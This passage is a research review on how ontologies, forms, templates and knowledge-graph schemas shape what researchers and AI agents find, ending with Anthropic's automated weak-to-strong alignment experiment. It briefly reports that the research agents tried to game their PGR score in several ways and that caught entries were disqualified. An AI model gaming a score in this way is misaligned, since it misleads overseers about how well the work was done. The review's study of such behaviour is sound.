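*Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) used the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to measure how unevenly annotations are spread across genes. The coefficient is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and close to 1 if a few genes have nearly all of them. Among annotated human genes, it rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew from about 32,000 to 185,000. The paper also simulated several patterns of growth. In the patterns that best matched the real record, genes that already had many annotations got a growing share of the new ones.

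Haynes and colleagues attribute this to a feedback cycle. In their account, a researcher runs an enrichment test, picks a gene that carries one of the significant terms, and publishes experiments on it. Curators then add annotations to that gene, while the unannotated genes on the original list are forgotten.

To test whether research follows the biology, Haynes and colleagues combined data on gene activity from over 41,000 patients with 104 conditions. The number of papers linking a gene to a disease did not correlate with the strength of the evidence in these data (−0.003), but it correlated weakly with the gene's number of GO annotations (0.110). Haynes and colleagues treat this as evidence that researchers prefer well-annotated genes. They did not observe how researchers chose genes, however, and because annotations come from papers, heavily studied genes would have more of them even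 if nobody consulted GO.

Databases are also not needed to explain why some genes get more attention than others. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers on each of 12,948 human genes from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as a gene's length and how much of its protein cells make. The predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the real numbers, and adding the number of papers on equivalent genes in other organisms helped raise this to 0.87. Much of the attention therefore goes to genes that were easy to study with older methods or that scientists already knew from animals and yeast.

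Stoeger and colleagues measured attention to genes but did not test whether GO influences it. GO may help to maintain the uneven attention they found, but their dates show that GO did not create it. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991, seven years before GO began, made up 16% of all genes and accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The inequality in papers per gene has also stayed constant since 2000, the year GO's founders first published a description of GO.

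More recent work supports both explanations to some extent. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) found that neglected genes often turn up in large experiments, and that researchers abandon them when summarising and writing up the results. An enrichment test could contribute to this, but so could an author's preference for a gene that reviewers will recognise. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, found that little-studied genes tend to have evolved more recently and to be less active, and are often active in only a few tissues. Such genes are probably harder to study, so some of the neglect may be reasonable.

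The gap has narrowed among some proteins. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) covers only annotations with experimental evidence, weighted by specificity. Inequality remained high from 2013 to 2022. But among proteins that already had annotations by 2013, the Gini coefficient for molecular function fell from 0.59 to 0.51, which suggests that curators and experimenters were filling in some of the sparser records.

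Curators can also fill gaps by inference. In *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, Feuermann, Mi and colleagues (2025) built family trees of related genes and worked out where each function had probably appeared or disappeared. The human gene *ATG7*, for example, gets one of its annotations from experiments on mice and yeast. The method covers about 82% of human protein-coding genes, compared with 68% for experimental evidence alone. It makes the database's contents more even without changing any category.

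### The same genes under different ontologies

Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, varied the contents and the schema separately. They took 104 lists of genes whose activity changes in disease, based on more than 23,000 samples. They ran an enrichment test on each list with every pairing of a yearly version of the ontology with a yearly version of the annotations from 2004 to 2015. They compared the significant terms with those from a March 2015 reference version using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of terms in both sets by the number in either. The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no terms in common.

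The median overlap was 0.27 with the 2015 annotations and the 2004 ontology. With the 2015 ontology, it was between 0.04 and 0.1 for annotations up to 2010 and rose steadily for later ones. Both the ontology and the annotations therefore had large effects, but changing the annotations had the larger one.

The first comparison keeps the experimental data the same while changing the categories, which is half of the test that the lock-in claim needs. Tomczak and colleagues did not measure the other half, which is what researchers would have gone on to study under different categories. The effects of categories and contents are also not fully separate. If an annotation uses a 2010 term that the 2004 ontology lacks, it can't be included under the 2004 ontology, so removing categories also removes some contents.

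Each effect delayed a finding about influenza. Scientists have known since 1981 that the body produces a signalling protein, interferon-gamma, in response to the virus. GO had no term for "response to interferon-gamma" until March 2008, so no enrichment test could report it. Up to 2011 curators had linked the new term to only 15 human genes, two of which were among the 967 in the influenza list. In 2012 the number of linked genes reached 87 and the term became significant. Tomczak and colleagues suggest that the extra annotations came from research prompted by the 2009 flu pandemic.

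*A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two other studies that found less instability. In one, results were surprisingly stable once similar terms counted as matches. In the other, about half of 2,500 gene lists gave stable results over time. The Jaccard index exaggerates some changes because it treats two nearly identical terms as completely different. But this cannot explain the whole difference for influenza, which had four significant terms with the 2004 version, none about immunity, and 112 with the 2015 version.

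### What counts as a function

A protein's sequence is a definite string of amino acids, but its function has no single definition, as Pitarch and colleagues point out, so GO's curators have to choose one. They define a biological process as a "genetically encoded biological module or program" with a specific objective, and they have been removing terms that do not fit. Aleksander and colleagues report that in about three years GO gained 768 terms and lost 4,173, for this and other reasons.

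One of the terms the curators deleted was "negative regulation of necrotic cell death", because they decided it described the outcome of disturbing a cell in an experiment. They also deleted "DNA methylation on cytosine", because they now treat a single chemical conversion as a molecular function. They moved many of its genes to a term for the larger process that the conversion serves. An enrichment test on those genes will now produce a different result, even without a new experiment. The definition also favours the view that genes are parts of a program. Someone who takes a gene's function to be whatever changes when the gene is disabled will find fewer terms for that function than before.

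### Categories as theories

The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli argues that ontologies such as GO are a kind of theory. A statement that one process is part of another is a general claim about biology that later evidence can refute. Curators base such claims on what experimenters know, and biologists rely on them whenever they use the ontology to interpret data. If Leonelli is right, changing a category is an ordinary part of science, and the deleted terms are hypotheses curators have given up.

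Her argument fits the curators' work better than it fits how most people use the ontology. *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology* (2018) suggests that many users know little about how GO is developed. They may treat its terms as facts to look up, as Bowker and Star would expect. But several features of GO make its claims easier to challenge.

Evidence codes let readers remove annotations they do not trust. In January 2015, software had assigned 57% of human gene annotations without a curator's judgement. Tomczak and colleagues found that 16% of human genes had 58% of the annotations when they excluded these, and 27% of genes had 69% when they included them. The bias toward a minority of genes was therefore present either way.

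GO's maintainers also archive every release and record the replacement for a deleted term when there is one. Tomczak and colleagues needed this archive to compare a decade of ontologies. If an alignment database overwrote its old categories, no one could find out what effect the change had.

For many years GO grew mainly through requests from curators who had a finding to record and no suitable term. Whole fields have also asked for better coverage, as when GO went from 12 terms for heart development to 280 in 2011. But these requests add terms to the three existing branches. People who think the terms should come from another source have had to build their own ontology. One group derived an alternative, NeXO, from clusters in the network of protein interactions. Many of its terms match GO's, and others are new. Pitarch and colleagues do not expect such ontologies to be widely used, because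 a cluster of proteins has no informative name of its own.

Negative annotations are the GO feature most relevant to recorded dead ends. A "NOT" annotation means that a gene product does not have a particular function. The code "ND", for "no biological data", means that a curator looked and found nothing to record. GO can therefore distinguish between a negative result, a lack of evidence, and a gene that nobody has looked at, whereas a blank problem field in the Shallow Review could mean any of these. But an enrichment test counts only positive annotations, and Stoeger and colleagues left out both kinds of negative entry when they ran one. An alignment database could record failures just as carefully, but those records would not affect an automated researcher whose queries return only successes.

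Software that depends on the Gene Ontology (GO) can remain out of date after the ontology is revised. Tomczak and colleagues cite a finding that many enrichment tools were using outdated annotations. Developers have since begun using GO with language models too. According to Aleksander and colleagues, developers at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative used GO as a "soft verifier" when training rBio, a model that answers questions about cells, rewarding it for answers that agreed with GO. A correct answer that GO did not yet contain would presumably have received no reward from this check.

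## Controlled experiments on fixed categories, with people and language models

The Gene Ontology's categories and annotations changed over the same years, so Tomczak and colleagues had to recompute old results to separate the effects of the two. An experimenter can avoid that problem by giving similar people, or the same language model, the same task but different forms to fill in. The most complete experiment of this kind with people took place on NL Nature, a Canadian website where volunteers report the plants and animals they see.

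### A species list and an open form

For four years, the NL Nature website had contributors pick a species from a list. An ecology professor wrote the list, biologists and users added to it, and it eventually settled at 343 species. For the experiment reported in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2019), Lukyanenko, Parsons and colleagues redesigned the site and randomly assigned each new member to one of two forms. One form kept the list, while the other accepted any name, however general, and any description, such as "has one antler". The researchers did not tell contributors that there were two versions.

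Over six months, 42 people opened the form with the list and reported 87 sightings, while 39 people opened the other form and reported 390. The gap was proportionally wider for species not on the list, with seven from the first group and 119 from the second. Reports on the open form also included a mosquito that entomologists later confirmed as new to the region, and a wingless wasp that may be new to science.

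These totals depend heavily on a few enthusiasts. One person submitted 236 of the 390 sightings, and the published standard deviation implies that one person also supplied about half or more of the 119 unlisted species. Lukyanenko and colleagues used a permutation test, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and both differences remained significant (p = 0.033 for sightings and 0.007 for unlisted species). Without the most active contributor, the other 38 people with the open form still averaged about four sightings each, twice the average for the list. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but we shouldn't expect another open form to collect 17 times as many unlisted species.

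Contributors using the form with the list could tick "Unknown or uncertain species" and type whatever they liked in a comments box, but few did. The site's records show that one person typed "otter", which the form rejected because it is not a species, and then recorded a little brown bat under the same entry. Another typed "black bear scat", failed twice, and settled for "Black Bear", so the database then contained a bear sighting when the contributor had apparently found only droppings. The researcher in the invented registry also settled for an available category when she entered her argument about the unit of assessment as "collusion".

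Scientists who use volunteers' data often worry that amateurs report only the more attractive animals. At NL Nature, the form may have caused part of this apparent bias. Users had rarely reported spiders, flies or mosquitoes, but the list contained few of them, and people with the open form reported some. Lukyanenko and colleagues suggest that people inferred from the list which sightings were wanted, though they did not test that explanation separately.

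### When the list is complete

A list can also fail even when it is complete. In a laboratory experiment, the same researchers showed 108 business students six pictures of plants and animals, for 40 seconds each, and asked them to record each one on NL Nature. Every species shown was on the list. Some students saw familiar species such as the American robin, and others saw species that few people would recognise.

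| Measure | Form | Familiar species | Somewhat familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that got any answer | List | 97% | 69% | 40% |
| | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that were correct | List | 83% | 12% | 2% |
| | Open | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Answers that named a species | List | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Open | 33% | 5% | 4% |

Answers on the open form were easier to get right, because "bird" counted as correct for a robin. But students with the list could have left a picture blank, and when they guessed at unfamiliar species instead, nearly all their answers were wrong. There was no sign that students found the list harder to use, or that it made them less likely to use the site again. A maintainer who asks users whether a form works may hear no complaints even when much of what they enter is wrong.

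In *The IQ of the Crowd*, Lukyanenko, Parsons and Wiersma (2014) had already reported three experiments with similar results. People classified things more accurately at a general level, and were more accurate overall when they could answer freely than when they chose from a set of options.

People who submit work to an alignment database know the subject, so business students are a poor guide to how they would behave. NL Nature's volunteers are a better guide because most knew a fair amount of biology. But biologists largely agree on what species there are, and a volunteer who finds a species missing from the list can point to a specimen. Someone whose idea is missing from a list of alignment problems first has to persuade the maintainers that it is a problem.

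### The cost of free description

Most scientists who use sightings need to know the species. The open form produced sightings that did not name a species 46% of the time, compared with about 6% for the list. Somebody has to identify those species later. To test how well this can be done, Lukyanenko and colleagues gave natural history experts the volunteers' descriptions of 16 organisms, without pictures. The experts identified 41% of the organisms on average, and about 60% of those they could recognise from a photograph. A machine-learning program did better, with an average F-measure of 0.76 (an accuracy score with a maximum of 1), but it only had to choose among the 16 species.

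They also presented the two approaches to a group of geographers. The ten who returned a questionnaire generally liked the open form, but one warned that it could produce a lot of useless data and require more cleaning. An open form moves classification from the contributor, who saw the animal, to an analyst who did not. The analyst can redo the classification later, as the critics of Study 329 did, but nobody can tell from the entry "Black Bear" that the contributor saw droppings unless the site kept the rejected entry.

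### Templates and the variety of model output

Language models will fill in many of these forms, and a format can narrow the range of what they write without forbidding anything. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) studied chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from a model's reply. They gave five small models the same instructions with and without the full template. The nine tasks included answering everyday questions, finishing stories and inventing news items.

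For six of the tasks, each model answered each of 512 prompts ten times. A separate program turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and diversity was the average distance between answers to the same prompt:

D = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors for two of the ten answers. D is 0 if all ten mean the same thing. For the other three tasks, they measured the entropy of the topics, places or titles that came up.

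Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story-completion task, diversity was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high without it, depending on the model. The four exceptions included travel suggestions from Tulu-3 and book titles from Qwen2.5. In one demonstration, 1,024 requests for a random news item produced items about sport, health and politics without the template, but almost only science items with it. The gap persisted at settings that made the models choose words more randomly.

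A chat template doesn't forbid any topic, but Yun and colleagues suggest that it narrows a model's answers because it appears so often in training that it comes to trigger a standard kind of answer. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones in the same layout restored only a little variety, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. If they are right, the effect of a database form would depend on whether it resembles something in the model's training. A form with fields for hypothesis, method and result resembles many published abstracts, so it might have this effect, but they tested only chat templates.

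Removing structure can make models perform worse too. On tests of arithmetic and of following precise instructions, models did best when the format matched the one used in training.

### Agents that repeat their records

An automated researcher that consults a database also sees earlier work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines agents that store their past attempts and look up similar ones when given a new task. The closer the new task was to a stored one, the more the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, a pattern the paper calls experience-following.

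Experience-following is useful when the stored attempt was good. If the attempt was bad, the agent can repeat the mistake and save the result, and a later search may then find two bad records. An old record can also look relevant to a task it doesn't suit. In tests of three agents on three different tasks, adding and deleting records more selectively raised performance by an average of ten percentage points.

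This is the best evidence here for feedback, since it shows how one output can become the template for the next. But the experiments varied which records the agents kept without changing the categories. Each task also had a measurable standard of success, and copying a good solution is often the right way to meet one. Someone looking for a neglected approach to alignment wants to avoid copying, and the results do not show how strongly agents would copy if the instructions asked for something new.

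### Knowledge graphs and new ideas

If automated researchers keep proposing the same few methods, the cause may be the language models rather than the database. *Toward Auto-Research* (2026) argues that language models asked for research ideas default to a few fashionable techniques, such as diffusion and attention, whichever paper they start from. If so, a database with some structure could make the ideas more varied.

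Several recent systems try to improve ideas by turning papers into a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by labelled relations. Their designers have to choose what the items are. *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (2025) breaks papers into problems, challenges and methods. An argument that the field assesses the wrong unit would not fit easily into these categories. *TrustResearcher* (2025) is meant to produce diverse ideas, but one of its search procedures starts from 20 items that already have many connections, and a neglected idea is unlikely to be among them. *Graph Your Way to Inspiration* (2026) builds its graph around authors and reports more novel and relevant ideas than those from rival systems. However, the systems also differ in how they search and prompt, so comparing their results reveals little about the effect of the graph.

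In *Graph2Idea*, Li, Tu and Han (2026) removed the graph from their system and left most of the rest in place. The full system gave the model relations between items in the retrieved papers, using a fixed set of labels such as "uses", "improves" and "limited by". The reduced version gave it the papers as ordinary text. Across 40 starting papers in language processing, an automatic judge rated 52% of the ideas as novel with the graph and 50% without it. Quality and feasibility each differed by one point. With at most 32 ideas per paper, two points is about 25 ideas, and Li and colleagues report no margin of error. Novelty fell further, to 47%, when they removed the step in which the model plans a direction before writing the idea.

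Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) test the categories more directly in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*. Their system extracts problems, methods, claims, limitations and other items from up to 20 papers on a topic, and links them in a graph with labelled relations. An agent explores the graph and develops a proposal. In one condition, they shuffled the labels on the relations but kept every item, its description and the pattern of links. A link that had read "improves" might now read "contradicts".

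They ran this on 40 topics from across the sciences, with up to five ideas per topic, using the language models GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. To score novelty, a program found the ten most relevant earlier papers for each idea, and three other language models rated from 0 to 10 how much of the proposed method those papers had already applied to the same task. Novelty was 10 minus the average rating. Correct labels changed novelty by −0.04 on GPT-5.4 (standard error 0.12) and by +0.19 on GLM-5.2 (standard error 0.13), and neither difference was significant.

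This null result is informative because the experiment could have detected a large effect. Within two standard errors, the labels could plausibly have shifted novelty by up to about 0.3 points on GPT-5.4 and 0.45 on GLM-5.2, while the whole system beat a single plain prompt by 1.3 and 1.9 points respectively. The scores are only a rough guide, since the judges' ratings correlated at 0.39 with those of human experts, on a sample that Yu and colleagues had also used to develop the measure.

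Shuffled labels are still a poor imitation of a rival schema, because they misstate how items are related instead of offering another way to describe it. An agent that reads the descriptions can often work out the real relation. The types of item also stayed the same, so the graph still divided research into problems, methods and results. Ideas can be novel without being varied, since an agent could propose 40 ideas that nobody has published, all built on the same technique.

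Other results from the same study are evidence against the view that structure narrows ideas. The agent had to make each change to the graph using one of four set operations, such as drawing an analogy, and software rejected changes in the wrong form. Removing the operations did not significantly change how novel the ideas were. The judges also rated how distinct the ideas for each topic were from one another. The full system scored 8.3 and 8.8 out of 10 on the two models, compared with 6.2 and 7.9 for the plain prompt. But an earlier agent with access to the same papers and no graph scored 8.0 and 8.7, so most of the gain in variety probably came from the papers and from developing the ideas in several steps.

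### Two schemas for the same documents

Some experiments replace one schema with another, but they test how well agents answer questions. In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) had five language models build graphs from three documents on AI risk, including the EU's AI Act. Each model built one graph with a closed schema of seven item types and six relations from a published ontology of AI risk, and another with labels it chose itself. The closed schema grouped misuse, hazards and threats under "risk".

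The models then answered 42 questions, and a separate model scored the answers from 1 to 5. All five did better with a graph than with no documents. Baldwin and Ghanavati conclude that the open schema matched or exceeded the closed one, but the differences are small. One model gained 0.55 points from the open schema and 0.46 from the closed one, while another gained 0.17 and 0.20. The graphs' contents also differed slightly between schemas, because a model could extract different facts under each one. The answering model also received the original passages behind the items it had found, so a crude category such as "risk" could do little harm to the answer once the search had reached the right part of the graph.

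In *Knowledge Conceptualization Impacts RAG Efficacy*, Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write database queries for two knowledge graphs, one about geography and one about people in the historical slave trade. Each graph had two alternative schemas. Both the structure of the schema and the way it was presented to the model affected the quality of the queries. This supports the claim that a schema affects retrieval, although the alternatives differed mainly in complexity and did not represent opposing views of the subject.

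Labels matter most when the rest of the record is hard to interpret. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) tested whether agents avoided certain traps on an industrial equipment system. Naming the data points and giving their units raised the success rate by 54.6 percentage points. Without a label, a reading could be a temperature or a pressure, whereas the items in the graph by Yu and colleagues had written descriptions. In an alignment database, a label on a two-line entry will therefore probably have more influence than the same label on a full paper.

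Some designers restrict agents to the schema on purpose. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) describes a system that refines its schema and then freezes it, which "closes off concepts and relations the agent may invoke". This is meant to prevent unsupported answers, but it also stops the agent from using any concept missing from the schema, even one the underlying model could otherwise use well.

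### The missing experiment

The most direct test of the lock-in claim would give AI agents the same records under two schemas. No one appears to have published such a test in any field of research. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) uses part of this design. It gives agents the same knowledge graph with no ontology, with one that experts curated, or with one derived from the data, but their task is to answer questions. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) adds a control with an empty ontology and the same surrounding software, which lets researchers separate the effect of the categories from the effect of the interface.

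A direct test on alignment records could use an empty schema and two complete ones, perhaps one that sorts by failure and method and another that sorts by the unit each study assesses. The experimenters would have to compare the proposals using categories from neither schema, or the result would depend on which schema's categories they used to count.

The test would also have to run longer than most of those above, which end after one answer or a few ideas. In the system by Yu and colleagues, every idea starts from the original graph, and the software discards whatever the agent added for the previous idea. No proposal becomes a record that could shape the next one, so the experiment can't measure feedback. Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers are closer to real research, but neither compares schemas.

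Whether the agents could read the papers would also matter. The agents in the study by Yu and colleagues saw only what the software had extracted, but an automated researcher with access to the full text could discover wrong labels, at least on the papers it chose to open.

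## Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents spend days on an open alignment problem and post their results where the other agents could read them. The researchers varied how the agents started and, in smaller trials, how agents looked up one another's findings, but they did not compare schemas. They also sorted the agents' ideas into a fixed list of categories to measure how varied the ideas were.

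### The problem and its score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed studying this by having a small model stand in for the human supervisor. The small model, or teacher, labels examples, some of them incorrectly, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The student already has abilities the teacher lacks, so it may learn the task without copying all the mistakes. In tests on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between itself and a teacher at roughly the level of GPT-2.

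Burns and colleagues called this fraction the performance gap recovered (PGR). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the student's performance after learning from the teacher, and "strong ceiling" is the student's performance after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

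A program can calculate PGR without anyone's opinion, which makes work on the problem easy to automate. Using the score also commits researchers to a view of the problem. Calculating it requires correct labels, which Burns and colleagues acknowledged nobody will have for tasks beyond human judgement. They also warned that small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people. A researcher who thinks this difference is the hard part of supervision would not be reassured by a PGR of 1.

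### Nine agents and nine directions

Wen and colleagues used two openly available models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each could train models in its own sandbox (an isolated workspace), send predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and share findings and code with the others. After five more days and 800 total agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

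The agents ran more experiments than the people did, and the forum post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people might have beaten them with the same number. The agents could check their score as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. They also tried to game the score in several ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

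Some of the gain carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

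Each of the nine agents had started with a different and deliberately vague direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without directions, which soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic, the team without directions still reached almost three times the human score, which would put it a little under 0.7.

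Both teams used the same model and worked on the same problem, so the difference came either from the directions or from luck. Luck is hard to rule out with only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their diversity measure by resampling the agents within a team, but this cannot show how much a second team would have differed. The benefit may also depend on the kind of direction. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later found no gain from giving agents different, specific human ideas.

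If the effect is real, a few words at the start can influence what agents propose for days afterwards. A database could have a similar influence by offering its headings as places to begin. The directions seem to have broadened the search, whereas under the lock-in claim, categories should narrow it. But each agent got a different direction, and a database that pointed every agent to the same "most neglected" heading would lose that advantage.

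### Eleven families

To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven method families. Three concerned the training data: data filtering, confidence weighting and curriculum. Five were ways of training or combining models: self-training, distillation, ensemble, loss function and evolutionary. The others were "unsupervised elicitation", "model internal" and "other". At each step they calculated Shannon entropy, the measure that the invented registry's maintainers used, from the share of active agents in each family. It is 0 when all the agents are in one family and rises as they spread out. Entropy stayed high for the team with directions and collapsed quickly for the other team.

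The result depends on where the families begin and end. Suppose three of the nine agents are working on data filtering, three on confidence weighting and three on curricula. Each share is 1/3, so:

H = −3 × (1/3) × log₂(1/3) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

In this setting, filtering removes examples whose labels look unreliable, weighting gives them less influence, and a curriculum leaves them until later. Another researcher could reasonably merge all three into one family called "deciding which labels to trust". That family's share would then be 1, and entropy would be −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. A chart that had shown moderate variety would now show none, even though the agents are still doing the same nine things.

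The same choice arises with the real ideas. Wen and colleagues describe five in detail, and all five involve deciding which of the teacher's labels to trust. One keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data. Another trains first on the half the teacher was most confident about, and a third softens the labels that are hardest for the student to learn. These would be one approach under a broad scheme, but could fall into several families under the list of eleven.

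Some ideas also fit more than one family. The highest-scoring of the five, with a PGR of 0.93, reads the student's internal activity, weights examples by confidence, refines the model by evolutionary search and combines 16 training runs. A labeller could justify "model internal", "confidence weighting", "evolutionary" or "ensemble", but the entropy calculation uses only one label per idea.

The "other" category causes the opposite problem. If nine agents had nine different ideas, all unlike anything on the list, Claude would have to label them all "other", and entropy would be 0. The measure therefore works worst for ideas outside the list, which matter most in a search for neglected approaches.

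The number of agents also limits entropy, to log₂ 9 (about 3.17 bits) for nine agents and 2.32 bits for five. Wen and colleagues left out late points with fewer than five active agents, but entropy could still fall earlier because some agents had finished.

The categories may also have favoured the team with directions. "Use interpretability tools" is close to the family "model internal", and "reweight the data" is close to "confidence weighting". Some of the measured variety may therefore come from the instructions. The gap in PGR does not depend on the families, so it is better evidence that the directions helped. But it doesn't show that they helped by increasing variety, because some of the directions may simply have been good ideas.

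All the named families are techniques for scoring better on the same problem. An agent that concluded that PGR was a poor test of supervision could not have submitted that conclusion, because the server accepted only predictions. A team could therefore reach maximum entropy without any of its members questioning the problem.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists deciding whether a body of research is broad enough as a task that is hard to supervise. Such tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Someone still has to judge breadth when choosing the families, even though entropy seems to turn that judgement into a calculation.

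### Ideas prepared in advance

Wen and colleagues also report several lessons from building the system. They saw these patterns consistently over many development runs. However, they did not validate the patterns at full scale and give no figures, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

In one trial, Claude generated a large pool of specific research ideas before the agents began, and the agents made much less progress than they did with vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, again including self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but did not work. Agents that had committed to them kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they could have switched to something else.

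A database of alignment research might generate such a pool by listing every untried combination of failure and method. If people with different views had supplied the categories, the list might be less skewed than Claude's, but it would still contain many ideas that look sensible but fail when tested. The trial suggests that agents should be free to drop an entry quickly, and that a heading may be a better starting point than a finished proposal.

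Fixed procedures had a similar effect. When Wen and colleagues required the agents to propose ideas, write a plan, code it, run a small test and then run the full training, the agents did worse than with no set workflow. The steps led them to run full experiments before checking the assumption behind an idea. Without the steps, they designed small tests of the assumption first. A submission form that expects a complete plan and a final result might encourage the same rush, although the trial tested instructions to agents, not forms.

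### Three ways to share findings

The agents needed to learn from one another's results, so Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing them. The first stored findings in a database that agents could query by keyword. The second gave agents a more flexible tool for searching the database. The third copied every finding into each agent's sandbox, where the agent could look through the files.

The local files worked best. Keyword search finds only what an agent thinks to ask for. The more flexible tool should have allowed deeper searches, but the agents still wrote keyword-like queries. With local files, they could browse and come across relevant findings they would not have known to look for. Wen and colleagues compared this to researchers who read widely and notice connections that a targeted literature search would miss.

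This is the most direct evidence so far about retrieval by automated alignment researchers. All three methods were meant to share the same kind of findings, so the difference seems to lie in how the agents accessed them. The result also suggests a partial remedy for the invented registry. There, a query for improvements of at least 20% missed the argument about pricing agents because its score field was blank, but an agent browsing the files might still open that record.

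The remedy may not work for a large database. Nine agents produce few enough findings in a few days for an agent to browse, but no agent can browse tens of thousands of papers. It would first need to narrow them down by searching or choosing a heading, and the schema would again affect what it saw. Maintainers could still let agents download whole sections of the database, including records with missing fields, so that they don't have to rely on queries.

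### When the score is the whole record

Wen and colleagues also considered how a system should choose its next idea. In evolutionary search, a program keeps the ideas with the best scores and alters them. It can maintain variety by giving extra chances to directions that few agents have tried, but it scores each idea only by its PGR.

They illustrate the weakness with a hypothetical failed run. Gradients determine how much each training step changes the model. If the gradients explode, the steps become so large that they can ruin the model, and the student may end up worse than its teacher, with a negative PGR. Evolutionary search might then abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the training logs could find the fault, correct the settings and run the idea again, perhaps with a strong result.

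Suppose the database entry for the first run contains only a method family, "loss function", and a PGR of −0.2. A later agent would reasonably count it as evidence against changing the loss function, because the entry would look the same if the idea had been tested fairly and failed. GSK could search for suicidal events classified as "emotional lability" because it had kept the doctors' words. The equivalent record here is the training log.

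The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 shows why some results need more than a score. The method used the model's own preferences between pairs of replies to correct the teacher's labels, but on production data these preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspected that the problem was how they had measured the preferences, because they had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first. If the result were recorded only as "Gained 0.5 points, not significant", the idea would look not worth pursuing. With their explanation included, other researchers can see an obvious experiment to try, which is to let the model reason before it chooses.

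The summaries also attributed this failure to the wrong method. The method tried on Sonnet 4 had reached a PGR of 0.78, compared with 0.97 for the best method. But Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method" in its summary, and The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the winning method had failed in production. An agent that built its records from the summaries would record that the best method failed on a production model, although Wen and colleagues don't report testing that method on one.

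An approach can also fail because of the models it is tested on. Wen and colleagues found that approaches involving reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in a prompt, mostly failed on the small models because those models were not capable enough. The same approaches might work on larger models, so a record of these failures should name the model and its size. Otherwise, later agents may avoid the approaches even when they have models capable enough to use them.

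### Logs for later agents

Automated researchers record every negative result by default. Wen and colleagues hope these logs can serve as a searchable record that saves people and agents from repeating failures, and as training data for new automated researchers.

Their own trials suggest that a searchable record will help less if agents can reach it only through keywords. Training a model on the logs avoids that problem, but logs from the team without directions would contain a great deal about self-training and little about approaches its agents hardly tried. A model trained on them might become better at diagnosing failures in self-training but even more inclined to propose it. Nobody has tested this, and training on failures could instead teach a model to abandon a failing approach sooner.

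Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents that share weights and training data are likely to produce more correlated research than people do. If a hundred copies of one model give up on an idea for the same mistaken reason, the database will contain a hundred records of failure but little more evidence than a single record would provide. A field naming the model that ran each experiment would at least let readers see that the records came from the same model.

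Wen and colleagues expect automation to free human researchers for vaguer and riskier work, which could broaden the field even if the agents' own work stays narrow. But their agents cost about $22 an hour and did best on a problem with a single score. Records of this kind of work will be cheap to produce in large numbers, and a database that measures activity by counting records could make the slower human work look negligible.

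## Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures

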